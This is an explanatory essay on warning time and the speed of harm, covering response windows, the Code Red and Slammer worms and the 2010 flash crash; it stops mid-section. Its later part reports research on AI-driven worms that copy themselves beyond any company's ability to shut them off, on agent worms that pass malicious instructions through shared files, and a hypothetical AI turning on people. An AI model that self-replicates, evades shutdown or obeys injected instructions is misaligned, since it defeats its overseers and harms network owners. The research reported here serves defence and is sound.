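# Warning time and speed of harm: which threats can be answered after they begin and which must be prevented

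## How warning time separates threats that can be answered from threats that must be prevented

Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a threat and the moment its harm becomes unacceptable. It determines what kind of defence planners can rely on against epidemics, computer attacks or missile launches. Health officials can find and isolate the first cases of a slow outbreak before most people are in any danger, but nobody can do anything comparable about a large asteroid once it has hit. If there will be time to stop a threat after it starts, it can make sense to keep watch and hold a response ready. Otherwise, whatever is going to help has to be in place already.

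### The response window

The harmful process starts at time zero. Harm then grows at some onset speed, which is often easiest to express as a doubling time, T, the time it takes for the number of victims or the damage to double. The detection delay, D, runs from time zero until someone recognises what is happening. The response time, R, runs from that recognition until countermeasures take effect, so it includes debating and deciding on them as well as carrying them out. The response window is the longest D + R that keeps the harm below a stated limit, L.

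(Warning time and the response window are easy to confuse. The window counts from the start of the harm. Warning time counts from the first usable sign, which may come long after the start, as with an infection that has no early symptoms, or well before it, as with an asteroid that astronomers spot years away. If the sign is there and nobody reads it, the warning time runs down all the same.)

Security engineers have used a simpler version of this sum since at least the 1990s. Winn Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998) writes it as P > D + R, meaning that a protection must delay an attacker for longer than detection and reaction take together. His example is a robbery at a jewellery shop. The plate glass gives almost no protection, so P is treated as zero. The alarm takes about a second and the police about two minutes, which leaves the robbers 121 seconds. A US military handbook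 on the security of buildings, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, applies the same rule to walls and doors, saying that the total delay from all the barriers should equal the time the guards need to arrive. It counts delay from when a sensor first detects the intruder, so a barrier he has already passed gives the guards no extra time.

A robber needs a more or less fixed number of seconds. A harm that feeds on itself has no fixed finishing time, and the defender has to work out the available time from its growth. If the harm starts at H0 and doubles every T, then by the time countermeasures take effect it has reached

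H0 × 2^((D + R)/T)

This has to stay below L. Dividing by H0, taking the logarithm to base 2 and multiplying by T gives

D + R < T × log2(L/H0)

The right-hand side is the response window. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting harm and the limit, and T is the time each doubling takes.

A threat is respondable if the detection delay plus the response time fits within its response window. It is prevent-only if no available response can stop it in time once it has begun, so defenders must stop it beforehand. A threat's category depends on the threat itself, the defender and the chosen value of L.

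Suppose a self-copying program starts on one computer, the number of infected machines doubles every day, and the network's owners can tolerate fewer than 1,000 infections. Reaching 1,000 takes log2(1,000), or 9.97, doublings, so the window is about ten days. The owners take six days to notice the program and three more to clean up, so the countermeasures take effect on day nine, with 512 machines infected and about a day to spare. The other rows change one or two of these numbers.

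| Doubling time | Detection delay | Response time | Response window | Infections when the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 days | 3 days | 10 days | 512 |
| 1 day | 5 days | 3 days | 10 days | 256 |
| 12 hours | 6 days | 3 days | 5 days | 262,144 |
| 12 hours | 5 days | 3 days | 5 days | 65,536 |
| 12 hours | 3 days | 3 days | 5 days | 4,096 |

If infections double every twelve hours instead of every day, the window for responding is half as long, and over nine days infections grow by a factor of 512 squared (about 262,000) instead of 512. Noticing a day sooner cuts infections by half when they double daily and by three quarters when they double every twelve hours, but in the faster case the owners still end up at about 65 times their limit.

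Owners often discover a problem from the damage itself, so the last row assumes they notice when 64 machines have failed, however long that takes. With faster growth, they notice on day three instead of day six. That is still too late, because the number of failed machines now doubles six times during the three-day clean-up. To keep the total under 1,000, they would have to notice when no more than 15 machines had failed.

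Owners who tolerate 10,000 infections instead of 1,000 gain only 3.3 doublings, or a bit over three days at the original speed. If the program starts on 500 machines at once, the original ten-day window shrinks to one day. The Slammer worm of 2003 doubled in seconds, so ten doublings would take less than two minutes.

The formula doesn't account for growth slowing as victims run short, or for the many countermeasures that only slow the spread, which in effect lengthens T from that point on. D and R are also guesses until the event happens, since a threat that a fully staffed team could handle on a weekday may be too much for the staff on duty over a holiday weekend.

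### How harm gets past a response

Some threats do not grow by doubling. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a wider scheme that covers them. It sorts extinction risks by the points at which people could stop them and identifies three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen. Response makes a catastrophe that has begun less likely to become global. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or leave survivors who can never recover. Although the paper is about extinction, its account of response also applies to smaller disasters with little change.

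Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain how a risk gets through the response layer by looking at how much damage it does before anyone can react and at the biggest single jump in damage after that. A *large* risk, of which their standard example is an asteroid strike, is already enormous when someone could first react to actual damage. In the inequality, H0 is at or above L, so the window is zero and faster responders would change nothing. Years of warning may still help, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count deflecting the asteroid as prevention because no harm has yet begun.

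A *leverage* risk starts small and then scales up in very few steps. A handful of people in a chain of command can start a nuclear war, and an attack on one weak point can bring down a piece of global infrastructure. A doubling time means little here, because the time to respond ends at the next big step, whenever that comes. Defenders get few chances, but blocking even one step helps a great deal. *Defence in Depth* recommends finding the leverage points in advance and aiming the response at them.

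A *cascading* risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. The inequality fits these risks best, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect response to matter most for them, because defenders can act at many points and early action helps much more than late action.

Which category a risk belongs in can depend on details nobody knows yet. One of their examples is an AI system that unexpectedly improves itself and turns on people. They class this as leverage if a single algorithmic advance triggers it, but say it might instead be a rapid cascade.

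Even a cascade can defeat its responders, and *Defence in Depth* gives three properties that help it do so. It may run on an extreme timescale, as ultrafast market events do. People may not recognise it as a danger, as with pathogens that have a long incubation period. Or it may impede cooperation, as when communication is poor, trust is low, or nobody can see who is breaking the agreement. In the inequality, extreme speed shortens T, late recognition lengthens D, and failed cooperation lengthens R, so even a slow threat may have to be prevented. An infection that doubles once a year takes ten years to grow a thousandfold, but responders cannot use that time if nobody recognises the infection for fifteen years.

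The remedies that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend work on the same terms. Defenders should detect damage early, keep response teams and plans ready so that little time passes between detection and action, and check that the cascade cannot disable the response itself. (Their example: do not keep the plan for a power cut on a computer.)

### When a response is not worth paying for

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also put the three layers into a formula. The probability p that a risk causes extinction is

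p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then gets past response and becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then gets past resilience and ends in extinction. Because the three multiply, halving any one of them halves p. So a planner with money to spend should look for the factor that is easiest to halve, and perhaps to halve again.

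In a made-up asteroid example, c is 1%, g is 98% and e is 10%, so p is a little under 0.1%. Better telescopes and a way to deflect the asteroid might halve c, and secure food supplies might halve e. Getting the same benefit from the middle layer would mean cutting g to 49%, which requires a response that works about half the time against an event that leaves no time to respond. They therefore advise against investing in futile responses and recommend strengthening prevention and resilience instead. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend spending on all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. That recommendation holds only for a fairly large budget, and they don't account for interference between layers. For instance, travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

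The advice against futile responses is sound for extinction, but it depends on counting only whether a risk gets through. A late response can be worthwhile when lesser harm matters too. The network owners in the fourth row of the table missed their limit badly, but they spared nearly 200,000 machines by noticing a day sooner, a benefit most of them would pay for.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the timescales that count as fast depend on the responder's abilities. Better technology and institutions may produce threats that cascade faster, and also defenders who react faster. A threat can therefore shift from one that can be answered to one that must be prevented, or the reverse, without any change in how it spreads. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how more capable models can both strengthen cyberdefence and enable attacks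 of unprecedented speed and scale. Whether defenders have time to respond depends on which side gains more, so a planner who ruled out a response five years ago should reassess that decision.

A threat is respondable if an available response would be quick enough, but people may still fail to use that response, even when the window is long. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that research on existential risk has concentrated too much on sudden, singular events, when slow and indirect processes can lead to the same end and may be more likely to. They treat risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, so a weak institution or widespread distrust of authorities can matter as much as the hazard itself. I think this calls for particular caution about R, because the arithmetic assumes that someone will act on the alarm.

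### Speed and irreversibility

AI companies draw a similar line when they decide which dangers need safeguards before they release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists "velocity and irreversibility" among the features of such dangers. These dangers typically lack adequate warning signs, so developers may have no time to react, and the report calls for preventative approaches. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only outcomes that are "instantaneous or irremediable" and leaves gradual or partly repairable harms to the company's other processes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the same criterion and credits an earlier version of Meta's document. For influence operations, however, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*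 (May 2026) prefers measures such as monitoring after release to testing the model beforehand, so it treats them as threats that can be answered after they begin.

The phrase "instantaneous or irremediable" combines two properties that can occur separately. A share price can collapse in minutes and recover the same afternoon. Extinction is permanent, but a species can take decades to die out, which leaves plenty of time for a rescue. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists the two properties separately, with one entry for risks that may materialise too rapidly for mitigations and another for those that are difficult or impossible to reverse. Irreversibility has no direct effect on T, D or R, but it lowers L because people will tolerate less of a harm that they cannot undo. A lower limit shortens the window, though a slow irreversible harm may still leave plenty of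 time.

### Reacting, and having the defence already there

Besides trying to stop an event, defenders can prepare for it with pre-installed defences, which are protections put in place beforehand that work without a fresh human decision, such as software patches, automatic trading pauses and air filtration. These defences act after the threat arrives, as a reaction does, but people decide on them months or years earlier. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place this kind of advance mitigation in their response layer because it reduces damage after the damage has started. For the question of timing, however, it belongs with preparation, since it has to exist before time zero. An air filter can therefore be the right defence against a prevent-only threat, even though it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a pathogen.

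Such defences change the inequality in different ways. If the invented program spreads by trying computers at random, and half the machines already have a patch that blocks it, half its attempts fail. The doubling time then rises from one day to two, and the response window from ten days to twenty. A locked door adds delay directly, as in the military handbook. An automatic trading pause removes people from both D and R, which then last only as long as the machinery takes to act.

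This is also why a failed inequality does not by itself mean disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the point about AI development, where consequential new capabilities may reach users faster than they can be assessed and responded to. Reaction alone will not keep up when that happens, but the safeguards may still be adequate, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold a model back until further controls are ready.

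Someone has to pay for a pre-installed defence in advance, often against an event that never comes, and has to guess what the event will look like. A patch, for example, closes only the hole its developers knew about. People who react after an event begins can see what is happening and change their minds, if they have time.

Either kind of defence can be centralized or decentralized. In a decentralized response, many people or organisations each decide for themselves what to do. A government can order a quarantine, or households can stay at home because they have read the news. A company can push a patch to every machine it manages, or thousands of owners can each install it when they get round to it. People who act separately don't lose time waiting for orders, and many independent observers who share what they see may notice trouble sooner than one agency would. But R in the inequality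 is the time until *enough* of them have acted to stop the growth. Those who hold back, because they doubt the danger or hope that others will bear the burden, can keep a cascade going for everyone.

When defences can be installed before an attack, people who are slow to install them matter less, as long as they finish in time. If an owner takes three months to install a patch, the delay does no harm if the attack comes in the fourth month, but if it comes in the second, the machine is as vulnerable as one whose owner never meant to patch it.

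## Code Red and Slammer, the worms of 2001 and 2003

Code Red and Slammer were computer worms, programs that copy themselves across a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Each used a security hole that Microsoft had already patched, about three weeks earlier for Code Red and about six months earlier for Slammer. Code Red still reached some 360,000 computers within fourteen hours in July 2001. Slammer reached at least 75,000 in January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. Researchers recorded both outbreaks closely enough to work out how long defenders had and what they would have needed to do in that time.

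### How a scanning worm grows

Every computer on the internet had a numerical address, and there were 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. A machine infected with either worm picked addresses at random and sent a probe to each. Most probes reached nothing the worm could infect, but occasionally one reached a vulnerable machine, which then began probing too.

Suppose N machines have the hole. A random probe hits one of them with probability N/2^32, so a machine that sends r probes a second hits, on average,

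β = rN/2^32

of them per second. This is the contact rate. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003), a simulation study of what it would take to contain a worm, puts the contact rate into the SI model, which describes infections that spread by random contact and from which nobody recovers. (The letters stand for susceptible and infected.) If i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, then

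di/dt = βi(1 − i)

New infections depend on i because every infected machine is searching, and on 1 − i because hitting a machine that already has the worm adds nothing. At the beginning 1 − i is close to 1, so growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/β. Once the worm has half the machines, half of its hits achieve nothing, and growth slows until there is almost nobody left to infect. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

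i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has half the machines.

How fast a worm spreads depends only on the product of r and N. A worm that attacks software with a tenth as many users spreads just as fast if it probes ten times as often, so running unusual software gives less protection than one might hope.

### Code Red

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye published a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July and did little harm. Its author had mistakenly made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly probed machines that were already infected or immune. Two eEye employees spent the night of 13 July taking the program apart.

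At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July a version without the mistake began to spread. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), counted infected machines by monitoring large blocks of mostly unused addresses, where almost all incoming traffic is stray probes. They found more than 359,000 in under fourteen hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. At midnight UTC the worm stopped spreading, as programmed, and began attacking the White House website. One estimate puts the cost of the epidemic, including later strains, above $2.6 billion.

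### Why Slammer was faster

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began attacking Microsoft's database software just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines.

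Slammer searched for targets at random, as Code Red did, but it didn't have to wait for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait until the other side replied or the attempt timed out. Even with about a hundred attempts running at once, an infected machine managed only about eleven probes a second. Slammer fitted into one 404-byte packet and could exploit the flaw in the database software without a reply, so each probe was a complete attack. An infected machine could send probes as fast as its internet connection allowed. The average early on was about 4,000 a second, and the fastest machine the researchers observed sent 26,000.

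Slammer had about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find as Code Red, but it probed about 360 times as fast. The formula for β therefore gives Slammer a contact rate about 75 times as high, reasonably close to the hundredfold difference that Moore and colleagues report.

After about three minutes, Slammer was sending 55 million probes a second, and its own traffic had begun to slow its spread. That traffic also caused most of the damage. The worm carried no instructions to delete or steal anything, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it overloaded networks badly enough to cause cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble with the emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington. They expect that a worm with a destructive payload would have done far more damage.

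### How long the defenders had

If a worm starts on one machine and must be stopped before it infects 1 percent of the vulnerable machines, the response window lasts 11.8 doublings for Code Red, where 1 percent is 3,600 machines, and about 9.6 for Slammer, where it is 750.

Published estimates of Code Red's doubling time differ. Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes in their paper on Slammer. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the S-shaped curve to the probes arriving at one site and found that each infected server found about 1.8 others an hour, which implies doubling every 23 minutes. The worm simulated in *Internet Quarantine* spreads faster than either estimate. With 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second, each infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes, so the number infected doubles in about 14.

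| Worm | Doubling time | Response window for a 1 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, measured (Moore and colleagues) | 37 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| Code Red, measured (Staniford and colleagues) | 23 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Code Red, as simulated | 14 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Slammer, measured | 8.5 seconds | 81 seconds |

(Some of the disagreement may be a matter of arithmetic. Moore and colleagues convert Slammer's rate of seven new victims per infected machine per minute into 8.5 seconds, which is really the time one machine needs to find one victim. The new victims start searching as well, so the total doubles in about six seconds. If the 37 minutes for Code Red comes from the same conversion, the true doubling time is about 26 minutes, close to what Staniford and colleagues found.)

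The 23-minute figure fits the course of the day best. At that rate, a worm that started on one machine at 10:00 would infect half of all vulnerable machines by about 17:00, and the fitted curve reaches its halfway point at 16:54. The simulated worm probably spreads faster than the real one because the simulation assumes that every vulnerable machine is always on and that every hit infects it instantly. Many of the machines the real worm infected seem to have been office computers that people turned off in the evening.

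So defenders had between four and a half and seven hours to stop Code Red at 1 percent. Moore, Shannon and claffy noticed the flood of probes that morning. At 16:30, six and a half hours in, a filter was installed on a campus router in front of one of the networks they were watching. By then, according to the fitted curve, the worm had infected about a third of its eventual victims. Other operators installed filters by hand, which gave their own networks some protection but did not halt the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded from the episode, in *Internet Quarantine*, that human administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours.

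People responded to Slammer much faster than to Code Red. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, which would have been excellent against Code Red but was about 45 times too slow for an 81-second window. Almost every vulnerable machine was infected before the first filter went up. The filters still helped by relieving congestion. They were also unusually safe, because Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and arrived on a port that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

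### What an automatic response would have to achieve

*Internet Quarantine*, published a few months after Slammer but modelled on Code Red, examines how fast an automated response would have to be. Moore and colleagues varied the defence's reaction time, what it blocked and who took part. They measured reaction time from an infection until the block was in force, so it includes both detection delay and response time.

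Moore and colleagues simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among 2^32 addresses and a worm sending ten probes a second. Chance matters a good deal, because a worm that finds a few vulnerable machines early by luck stays ahead. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55 percent of the machines on average and 80 percent at the 95th percentile. The researchers thought it unwise to plan for the average, so they ran each setting at least 100 times and reported the 95th percentile. They measured the infected share after 24 hours, which they took as the least time in which motivated specialists could develop and distribute a cure. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept that share to 1 percent.

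The simulations compared address blacklisting, which drops everything sent by a machine known to carry the worm, with content filtering, which drops any packet containing a recognisable piece of the worm. In the ideal case, where every machine on the internet applied the block and received the information it needed at the same moment, blacklisting worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes and content filtering if it was under two hours.

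The 20 minutes are 1/β, the average time an infected machine needs to find another victim. If the defence cuts machines off sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. With any longer delay it keeps growing, and at two hours the worm gets every vulnerable machine within the day. Blacklisting has to begin again with each new infection, so it gains nothing from the worm's having started small. A content filter needs to learn about the worm only once, and can use all the doublings between the first machine and the limit. (The simple calculation in the table gives 2.7 hours for this worm. The simulated limit is lower, mostly, it seems, because it allows for bad luck.)

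Faster worms leave far less time to respond. If a worm sends 100 probes a second, holding it to 10 percent of machines requires blacklisting to begin within three minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering has to begin within two minutes. Slammer was close to this second case. Multiplying probes per second by vulnerable machines gives 300 million for Slammer (4,000 times 75,000) and 360 million for the simulated worm.

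### Who has to take part

All these limits assume that everyone takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues then dropped that assumption. They used a map of the internet's 11,582 networks on the morning of the Code Red outbreak and placed 338,652 of the worm's actual victims in them. They kept the Code Red settings and assumed content filters with a two-hour reaction time, which had been enough when everyone took part.

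In one set of runs, customer networks such as companies and universities filtered traffic at their own borders. Even when 75 percent of them did so, the worm reached more than a quarter of all vulnerable machines within a day. In another set, the largest internet providers filtered everything that crossed their networks. Twenty providers confined the worm to a minority of machines, and forty kept it below 5 percent.

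The providers do much better because they carry other networks' traffic. A company that filters its own border can't block a probe passing between two networks that don't filter, but a large provider may well carry that probe. The ten largest providers were on almost 90 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines. Filtering by half the customer networks, over 5,000 in all, contained the worm less well than filtering by the 100 largest providers.

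This is a serious problem for decentralized response. Border filtering failed to protect everyone, but it may have served the people who used it quite well, since a quarter of machines is about what the worm would infect if it swept through the networks that had stayed out and barely touched the others. The forty providers would not need a common owner or a government in charge, but they would need to recognise the same worm and block it within two hours, which Moore and colleagues expected to take extensive cooperation.

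The providers also fail to contain a faster worm. The 100 largest covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but they could not keep a worm sending 100 probes a second below 18 percent of machines, even when they reacted in less than a second. They covered 98.9 percent of the paths between individual machines, which left about one path in ninety open, and reacting faster does not block those paths. A worm confined to them spreads roughly as if its contact rate were one ninetieth as high. At Code Red's ten probes a second, it would double about once every 22 hours, and the defenders would have the day they need to prepare a cure. At 100 probes a second, it would double about every two hours and grow about 1,800-fold in a day. The simulated outcome is worse than this estimate, probably because the open paths are concentrated inside networks with many vulnerable machines.

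### The patch that already existed

A patch could have stopped Slammer without any of this. The researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released the patch before the flaw became public. Owners had about six months to install it, whereas any response after the worm began spreading had to come within a minute or two.

Patching also avoids the difficulty with partial participation. A patched machine is safe no matter what its neighbours do or how fast the worm spreads, so nobody needs to coordinate. Patches also slow a worm's spread, but this would hardly have mattered for Slammer. With half the machines patched, the worm would still have doubled every 17 seconds, too fast for anyone to react, but it would have infected half as many machines. Ordinary decentralized hardening would therefore have worked if people had done it.

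Code Red may help explain why owners didn't patch their machines. The number of infected machines rose at the start of the working day and fell in the evening, which is unusual for web servers. Moore, Shannon and claffy suspected that many were desktop computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. After the July outbreak, the researchers tested 10,000 of the affected machines each day. Despite heavy news coverage and a predicted return on 1 August, the patched share rose by only about 1.5 percent a day in the last week of July. It rose from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm returned. By mid-August, owners had patched about 66 percent of the affected machines in the United Kingdom and 13 percent in China.

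Even this late patching probably helped. Staniford and colleagues found that on 1 August each infected machine infected 0.7 others an hour instead of 1.8, so infections doubled about once an hour instead of every 23 minutes. They inferred that owners had patched more than half of the vulnerable systems. The direct survey, which is better evidence, found that owners had patched about a third. Filtering by providers may account for some of the difference.

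A defence can also slow worms without anyone knowing in advance which vulnerability they will exploit. *Internet Quarantine* discusses a proposal to limit how quickly each computer may contact addresses it has not contacted before. If every machine had such a limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most legitimate use. That could have lengthened Slammer's window from 81 seconds to about 13 minutes, which is too short for people to agree on a response but perhaps long enough for an automatic filter to act.

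### Slow worms

A fast worm is easy to notice because infected machines suddenly contact thousands of unfamiliar ones, and an automatic detector can look for that. Staniford and colleagues worried more about a worm that would spread only when an infected machine communicated normally with another, travelling along with the legitimate traffic. It would spread much more slowly, but apart from slightly larger transfers there would be no unusual pattern to detect. They estimated that such a worm could have taken over more than ten million machines on the internet of 2002.

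An attacker who writes such a worm accepts a longer doubling time in exchange for a longer detection delay, which can help the attack greatly. If nobody notices the worm until it is everywhere, defenders are worse off than they were with Code Red, because they cannot tell which machines have it.

Speed and concealment can also go together. CodeRedII, a worm unrelated to Code Red that appeared in August 2001, waited a day on each newly infected machine before spreading, so anyone who checked the logs from when the trouble started would find nothing unusual. Slammer's nonstop scanning revealed the infection. Moore and colleagues think that if the scanning had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and the worm's author might have kept a hidden presence on 75,000 machines for later use.

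### Worms that use AI

Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that spread to thousands or millions of systems. Better security has made that much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage from the two largest, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, at about $1 billion and $10 billion. Both used a leaked exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed, and again a patch had been out for months. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its creators had accidentally included a kill switch. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of the two attacks could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

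Halstead and Righetti argue that the hard part of building such a worm is finding an exploit that works on widely used software, needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. AI could enable many more people to find one. In a survey conducted between July 2025 and January 2026, they asked security experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months. On that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The survey had about twenty respondents, so this is a rough guide at best. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative because models became much better at developing exploits in 2026.

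AI can also change how a worm behaves. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that works out a separate attack for each machine it meets. The researchers released it fifteen times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common weaknesses. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. It ran on a freely available language model hosted on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have shut it off. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

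This is very slow by the standards of 2003. The worm went from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every day and a half on average, though it presumably spread faster at first. Gizmodo reports that the researchers expect the time to shrink as hardware and models improve. For now, a defender who could see the worm would have hours or days to act.

Defenders would have weaker tools against the prototype than against Code Red. A single patch stopped Code Red on any machine that had installed it. Nicolas Papernot, who led the prototype's development, explains in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that defenders now have to anticipate every weakness a device might have, including reused passwords and badly configured databases, which no software update will fix. Content filtering would also be less effective. *Internet Quarantine* noted that if every copy of a worm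 looked different, a filter would need a new signature for each infected machine and would do no better than blacklisting. Defenders would then have to isolate each infected machine before it infected the next. They had 20 minutes to do this with Code Red. The prototype averaged about five generations in a week, so they would have more than a day, if they noticed each infection promptly.

It is hard to judge from this experiment whether they would notice, because Guan and colleagues deliberately did nothing to help the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as better evidence of adaptation than of stealth, and points out that dividing up networks, isolating machines, revoking stolen credentials and patching all still break the worm's paths. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer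 purely theoretical,' study finds* doubts that the most powerful models could spread this way, since they are enormous and copying one across a monitored network would attract attention. That is a good argument about the largest models, but the Toronto prototype used one small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and machines too weak to run it could use the copies running on other machines.

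Anthropic also warned about small models in October 2026. The company believes they may be only months away from copying themselves between internet-connected gadgets without human help, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) gives smart televisions and ovens as examples. Papernot stresses that a person still has to launch such a worm. He also wants mandatory reporting of security incidents, because researchers learn only what AI developers choose to release and need more information to develop countermeasures quickly.

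Another kind of worm needs no software flaw. It can spread between AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for people. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines how malicious instructions can pass from one agent to another through the files and shared messages they read. An owner who has installed every patch is still exposed, because agents are built to read these files and messages.

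## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down more than 4 percent that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index had lost almost 1,000 points, its largest fall within a day until then. As with Slammer, nobody was quick enough to step in. But one important exchange had an automatic pause in place, and most prices were back to normal within half an hour.

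The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the share markets involved, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the futures markets. Their staffs reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

### A large order and too few buyers

The crash began in the E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500, which is an index of large US companies. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Traders settle the E-Mini in cash, and one contract was then worth about $55,000. News that affects the whole stock market tends to move the E-Mini first.

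A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. In an electronic market, this depends on the order book, which lists waiting offers to buy just below the current price and offers to sell just above it. A big sell order uses up the highest offers to buy, then the next highest, and the price falls until new buyers arrive.

Liquidity was already thin that day because of worries about European government debt. By 2:30 pm, waiting buy orders in the E-Mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program was set to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes. In a comparable earlier sale, the company had traded partly by hand and partly with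 programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, were probably among the first buyers. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of individual accounts to class 16 of the day's 15,422 E-Mini accounts as high-frequency traders. Those 16 did more than a quarter of the trading but rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, so they could pass the big order along but couldn't absorb it.

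By 2:41 the high-frequency firms had built up about 3,300 contracts, and over the next four minutes they sold some 2,000 of them while the price fell 3 percent. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program, which sold in proportion to volume, sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, passing many of them back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds, about nine times as fast as in the preceding four minutes. Buy orders worth $58 million were left, under 1 percent of the morning's level.

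From 2:32 to 2:45, the fund and other investors reducing their holdings sold at least 80,000 contracts net, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The fund's program sold 35,000 of these, slightly more than the gap between the two totals. Its selling may well have set off the crash, although others might have sold more if the fund had sold less.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. While prices were falling, these firms managed their holdings much as they had on the three previous days. They habitually take the last few contracts at a given price just before it moves. This does little harm in a calm market, but in a thin one it speeds up a fall already under way.

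The E-Mini's steep fall began at 2:41 pm and passed 5 percent about four and a half minutes later. Someone at the exchange who wanted to keep the fall below 5 percent, but waited for a 3 percent drop before concluding that something was wrong, would have had less than half a minute left to decide and act. Earlier signs of trouble, such as an unusual number of brief pauses in individual shares from about 1 pm, didn't show that a crash would follow.

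### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 a safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. It is meant to prevent chain reactions of falling prices, which stop orders can cause. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a stated level. Investors use stop orders to limit losses, but each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that trading resumed slightly higher, at 1056.75, and that the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. Since it had sold only 35,000 contracts before the pause, it must have sold some 40,000 afterwards, into a rising market. Enough buyers had returned to absorb the order that had started the trouble.

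The regulators' staffs credit the pause with giving traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. The timing fits that explanation, but a single episode can't rule out that lower prices would have attracted buyers at that moment anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues want exchanges to use short pauses more readily, followed by an auction to restart trading.

Five seconds is too short for people to discuss what to do. If the pause worked, it was because the exchange had installed it beforehand, so nobody had to recognise the crash or decide how to respond.

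### Firms that protected themselves

Trading in individual shares was most disrupted after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Many market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares, had trading systems that stop automatically when prices move too far. At about 2:45 a lot of these systems stopped.

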